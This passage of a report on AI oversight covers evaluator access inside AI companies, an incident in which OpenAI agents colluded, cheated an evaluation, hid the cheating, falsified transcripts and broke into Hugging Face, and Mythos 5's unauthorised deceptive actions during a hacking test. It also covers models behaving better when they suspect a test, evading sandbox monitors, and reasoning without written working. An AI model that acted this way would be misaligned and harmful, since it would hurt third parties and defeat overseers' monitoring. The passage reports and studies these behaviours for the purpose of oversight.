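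More capable models also need closer supervision during a test. In July 2026 the British institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and switched off key safeguards to see how well the models could hack. Nolan reports that they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring, which will add to the cost of every such test. Testers must also work out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

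Automation helps least with deciding what a result means. Every model Anthropic tried could quickly reproduce the code in the Amazon report, but Anthropic and the government then took 18 days to settle how to respond.

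## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

A government tester usually receives a nearly finished model and judges it by its answers. Those answers reveal little about how the company trained the model, what its staff already use it for, or who responds to an internal alarm. Since 2025, a few independent evaluators have been gaining more access to this kind of information, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside their companies.

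### Levels of access

Early outside tests took place shortly before a model's launch. Evaluators sent the model tasks through an interface much like the one customers use and scored the results. OpenAI has supported such tests since it released GPT-4 in 2023. Such tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than the earlier o1. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

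An evaluator who reads a company's internal documents can see how the company reasons about risk. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage work inside the company. METR received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. Evaluators can also openly disagree with the company after such a review. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in a later Anthropic report would probably not have justified the conclusion that automated AI research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR accepted the conclusion only because newer evidence, including its own tests, supported it. But a reviewer depends on the company to supply the right documents.

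Evaluators can also study models that a company has not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also described how their staff used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies approved which non-public facts the public report could include.

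Evaluators who work inside a company can read its code, inspect the records of a training run and talk to engineers. They may come across a document they would never have known to request. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this level of access on three grounds. Testing a model at launch misses any harm from the company's earlier internal use of it. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a final test is less reassuring. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers, had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. The points are still sound, and METR had made the one about internal use in January 2025.

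### The two arrangements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon pledged the same. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving this access to six METR staff. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings).

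| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR charged no fee for its main assessment; Anthropic supplied computing credits, equipment and workspace | OpenAI supplies access, tools and computing power |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic set a broad remit, with access close to that of its own risk team | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a specific scope |
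| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | OpenAI, for the same reason; Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |
| Who may publish | METR; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

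The two arrangements differ most in scope. If METR's staff at Anthropic notice something odd in one system, they should be able to follow it into another, as a member of the company's risk team could. The assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks.

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI, examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.
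- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire is analysing the models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

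NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. The commentator Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator.

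The critics are right that an agreed scope gives assessors much less access than an employee has. An assessor who can examine only one training run will not find a problem in another, and OpenAI knows in advance where the assessors will look. But one advantage of the narrow task is that Apollo's four claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them, whereas an evaluator with general access could spend months in a company and leave with little more than an impression.

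OpenAI's rules on publication are also more detailed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had listed the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before publication. Under the agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

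That rule protects OpenAI from having a junior engineer's guess published as a fact about the company. It also means that if an employee warns about something with no written record, the public may see only a note that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

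### What inside access has revealed

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

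Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. METR needed only the unredacted report to see this, so evaluators can get some of the benefit of deep access by reading documents, without working on site.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess its speed of progress. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

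Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

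This is far better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside scientists would have been most useful for this kind of evidence. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports may reveal more. Judging by this one, even a company that cannot veto a report can remove much of what readers would need to challenge the report.

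The other large exercise of 2026 took place at OpenAI, where Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. METR published their review in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. The reviewers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, had only three weeks, but they could read internal code and documentation. Outside testers could hardly have assessed the monitoring, because it is not part of the product that customers use. METR had published a similar review of Anthropic in March, which also found weaknesses.

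OpenAI responded well. It let METR publish a summary and has preliminarily agreed to another review of its monitoring. It also told reporters that it had fixed every problem affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR has not checked this (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). The next review could check this claim if it covers the same problems.

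But OpenAI had good reason to fix these gaps, as it had with the flaws that government testers reported. Its response is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if evaluators found a reason to delay a major release.

### Why companies keep evidence secret

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help people misuse its models and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It gave a similar reason for the redactions in METR's assessment, saying they removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

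Companies have two legitimate reasons to redact material. A description of how to evade a safeguard would help attackers, and a training method that took a year to develop would help competitors. The second reason is harder for outsiders to assess, because a company that wanted to slow a dangerous race would redact much the same material as one that only wanted to stay ahead for profit.

Giving secrets to evaluators also has risks. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains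 that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence as possible. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, she writes, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

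She concedes that limited staff and commercial secrets make complete openness impossible. In its report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, METR explained its methods but left out its code and prompts. The redactions at Anthropic came six weeks after her essay and were much more extensive.

### If every developer had to host evaluators

So far the evaluators have worked mainly with companies that invited them. A rule that covered every frontier developer would need many more people. METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, or two and a half people for eleven weeks, and addressed one main question at one company. Suppose that evaluators repeated it twice a year at each of the 12 companies that METR had counted with published safety frameworks by December 2025:

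27.5 × 2 × 12 = 660 person-weeks

That is about 14 people working 46 weeks a year. Apollo's project at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years, so repeating it once a year at all 12 companies would take another 24 people. A permanent team of six at each company would take 72 people.

Money for a group of that size seems to be available. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, this amount would fund 72 people for about two years.

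Suitable people are harder to find because they need to understand how companies train the most advanced models, and the companies want to hire them too. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have declined. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks to become an evaluator at Anthropic.

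California had the same difficulty finding teachers for its smaller classes. A large consulting firm such as Accenture could supply staff much faster than a nonprofit, but it has more commercial relationships to protect and less experience testing whether a model is deceiving its examiners. Evaluators can train newcomers, and AI could do much of the data analysis. But if a rule took effect within a year, many companies would probably host less capable evaluators than those in the pilots.

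A few organisations already do much of the evaluation work. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with the British AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This overlap helps because a team that has seen several companies can tell whether one of them is unusually careless. But a mistake in METR's methods could go unnoticed across checks that look independent of one another, and each new company it works with adds to the secrets an attacker could steal from it.

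Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess, as Gujarat's auditors did until a central fund paid them. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it lacks the same financial reason to be lenient. But it still needs access, which a company can withdraw as easily as a factory could change its auditor.

Personal ties are a further difficulty. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports, which is good evidence that it does not simply protect its friends. Strict rules on personal ties would also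 exclude many qualified evaluators, because the field is small and its members often know one another.

Gujarat's other remedies are harder to copy. A lottery for assigning evaluators works poorly if only four or five organisations are qualified and each has a different speciality. Repeating a sample of the work is more practical. A second team could receive the same access and check a few of the first team's conclusions, but the company would have to open its systems to more outsiders.

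The biggest problem with a voluntary system is that companies with a lot to hide have little reason to take part. A law could require them to admit evaluators but could not make them helpful. An unwilling company might give evaluators a desk and a password, answer only the exact questions asked, and warn its staff to say as little as possible. METR's interviews at Anthropic were useful because employees were willing to explain what the data meant. The pilots cannot show how much evaluators would learn without that help.

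### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks, and Amodei called these examiners a precedent in his September essay. The comparison fits in some ways. Examiners who stay for years learn a bank's routines and can notice gradual changes that a short inspection would miss. They also risk becoming too sympathetic to the people they see every day.

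But US bank examiners have legal authority. A bank cannot refuse to let them in or choose a more lenient team, and it must show them its records. If they find serious problems, their agencies can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR has no such powers, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR does have.

Bank examiners also control their own timetable. In May 2026, US regulators decided to postpone some examinations of banks' cyber defences while the banks dealt with Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). At OpenAI, by contrast, the assessors' timetable is part of their agreement with the company.

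The source of funding is a less important difference than it might seem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank regulators, gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises. This causes less trouble than similar payments did in Gujarat because a bank cannot withhold the fee when it dislikes a finding.

METR has more freedom than a bank examiner in one respect, because it can publish its conclusions, while bank examination reports are normally confidential. But publicity is almost the only pressure METR can apply, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken an examiner, who can order a bank to act on evidence the public never sees.

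A law could give AI evaluators similar powers, or require them to report to an agency with those powers, but someone would still have to use them. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

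## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: testing one agent and running many

A bank usually changes little in the year after examiners inspect it. AI models change faster, and a model may also act differently when thousands of copies run at the same time. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

The models were running as agents. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, search the internet or edit files. It works through a long task step by step, without a person approving each step. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the more access an agent has, the more harm its mistakes can do. A developer can run the same model as many agents at once, each with its own task and record of what it has done.

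### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened instead.

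The test's designers estimate that, because of a mistake in the test, 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on July 8 some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the group useful information.

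Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They spent most of their later effort disguising how they had done it, because they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the break-in.

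On July 11 one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. They seem to have been looking more for clues about how the scorer worked than for answers to copy. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. At least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

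Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Warnings and consequences

There had been warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. On July 4 the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, fixed the flaw that had given agents control of the shared system, and switched to a fresh copy of it, which erased their messages. It let the experiments restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The repair had fixed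 one flaw, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. OpenAI later concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as people intend) as a failure of security.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the affected credentials, bringing in outside investigators and informing the police. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. In its August technical report, it promised several main remedies, including stronger barriers around research computers, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central team for incidents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

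About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Pre-release testing would therefore have missed this model, and the US framework finalised in August probably would have too. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking safeguards switched off for the test.

### Too much for people to read

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls expecting the activity to come from one initial agent or from a test designed for several agents. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

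The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

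The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer.

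It would have taken much less reading to notice that something was wrong. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands". The 1,200 on the message board would then be 6% of the total, and the chance that a random sample of 50 transcripts included at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ = 95%

With 50,000 agents, a sample of about 125 would give the same chance. A reviewer would still have to recognise the messages for what they were, but in this case reading even a modest sample while the agents were running might have been enough to raise an alarm.

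Commenters on LessWrong object that OpenAI set narrow limits on the investigation. The company chose the dates and agreed to only seven questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. In OpenAI's defence, it had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete.

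METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, while drafting the report, it considered whether being harsh might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

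The incident is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, since OpenAI had told these agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and removed some of their safeguards. It better illustrates what testing agents individually can miss. ExploitGym scores each agent on its own task, so its scores would not have shown what 1,200 agents would do together. Interaction between agents is one of three reasons why a model in wide use may differ from the one evaluators tested. The other two are that the model may recognise tests and that more capable versions soon replace it.

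### Interaction between agents

When agents affect one another, the result is a spillover, like the driver shortage that Uber's coupons caused. Two experiments in 2026 measured spillovers between agents under controlled conditions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per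 patient, so the agents had to miss either the safety target or the cost target.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator could not have used the single agent's score, or even the team's results on a different task, to predict how a team would behave.

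Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, and less likely to fix a danger if they found one. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the software, found a danger and tried to fix it. The same adjustment explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

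The remedies are better evidence for this explanation because the researchers introduced them deliberately. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the teams' score on the sepsis task by 26 points, enough to close the average gap. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. So the loss of safety in teams is at least partly a design problem that developers can fix if someone tests the team.

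The size of the gaps is less informative because Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier work had already found that teams were less safe, and tested only Anthropic's models.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a limited resource. They compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could communicate. They tested 77 scenarios across four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

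| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar with urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

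In the computing task, most agents in the larger teams took no action, a problem that would have looked less serious in a small test. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

The single agent does better partly because it receives everyone's requests in one place. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams often failed to book an urgent patient even when one agent had all the relevant facts. Telling the teams to find a same-day appointment and finish the booking raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Each remedy worked only where it matched the cause of the failure. Appointing a lead agent helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders,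 where Paliskara and colleagues had more success with a rule that agents must read their messages before completing an order.

The agents in these experiments cooperated badly even though they were supposed to work together, while the agents in the July attack cooperated well enough to break into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The experiments therefore don't explain the attack, but the experiments and the attack both suggest that a group's behaviour is hard to predict from tests of its members.

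### Test awareness

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it has a chance to cheat.

Suppose, for example, that a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If every run is a fair sample of its behaviour in use, the true rate of misbehaviour is very probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce 1,000 clean runs less than 5% of the time. But suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 runs then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and by the same standard, 40 clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%.

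There is still no evidence of bad behaviour, although the evidence of good behaviour has become much weaker. The true rate of bad behaviour could be zero in both cases. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway.

Researchers can test whether awareness matters by changing what a model is told about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes adding one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat. The sentence told the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding it reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether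 the model is told about a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during audits and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

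Believing that a situation is simulated can apparently make a model behave worse. In the British institute's hacking test of July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. This mistake only partly explains the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The incident also set back oversight, because the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations only around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure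 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Newer models misbehave less often on some tests. Even without the added sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 on peralice's task. Across a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Newer models also behaved better when researchers reran the British test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

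Both may have contributed. Neither model was given an explicit label, so the fall from 57% to 34% is hard to attribute to awareness of one, though Fable 5.2 may have guessed what it would have said. peralice found that Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer. The improvement is encouraging, but the tests cannot yet show how much of it carries over to ordinary use.

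### Growth in capability

METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that gives:

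2^(12 / 3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

At this rate, the length of task that models can handle grows about tenfold a year. It would grow about 26-fold over the 17 months of Kenya's contract-teacher trial, and about a hundredfold over the two years of Gujarat's audit trial. The Kenyan teachers changed little during their trial, but an equally long trial of AI oversight would end with models that can do far more than those it started with.

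The trend could slow, and a model that handles tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Some lessons from a pilot last longer than others. Whether a company gives evaluators the documents they ask for depends little on which model it is selling, but a finding that a model cannot escape its sandbox may not hold for the next release.

Evaluators can fall behind even before a release. METR (2026) based its published assessment of Mythos 5.2 on September 23 observations of an early version, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

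Greater capability can also weaken one of the main methods of oversight, which is reading a model's written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the British institute's December findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take students up to about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

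The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

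## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Nearly all the evaluators and testers described so far worked with companies that had agreed to give them access. But New York City's Local Law 144 applies to every employer in the city that uses certain hiring software, whether or not the employer wants an audit. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

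The city introduced the law for all employers at once rather than expanding a measured pilot, so there is no earlier effect from which to calculate a loss at scale. The law is still useful because it shows how firms behave when they have not volunteered for oversight.

### What the law requires

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers' main duties are to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants in the city that the software will be used and which characteristics it assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but employers have to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

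The audit compares how often people of different sexes, races and ethnicities get through a stage of hiring. DCWP (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, set out the calculation in its final rule. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. In this invented example, the software screens 350 applicants:

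| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 57 | 38% | 0.76 |

If the software gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

US regulators and courts have long used a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that a hiring process deserves a closer look if the ratio is below 0.8. The women's ratio of 0.76 is below that threshold, though three more successful women would have raised it to 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it may be breaking federal or state laws against discrimination.

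The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, software is covered if its score counts for 40% of a hiring decision, an interview for 35% and a work sample for 25%. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, and never lets the score overrule other conclusions, the same software is exempt.

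### The missing audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices at 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

These numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in ways they considered exempt. But some may not have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. In each case, an outsider sees only a website with no audit on it and cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

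The compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if only 20 of the 267 employers used covered software, but 7% if 200 did. Researchers who scored AI companies on their White House commitments did not have this problem, because every company they scored had signed them.

The count has other limits. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also missed at least two audits, which the researchers found by writing to the employers. The missed audits are also evidence against the law, because an ordinary applicant is unlikely to search as hard as a trained student.

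Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found more audits, but still for few employers. By November 2024, they had collected every public report they could find, 44 in total, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

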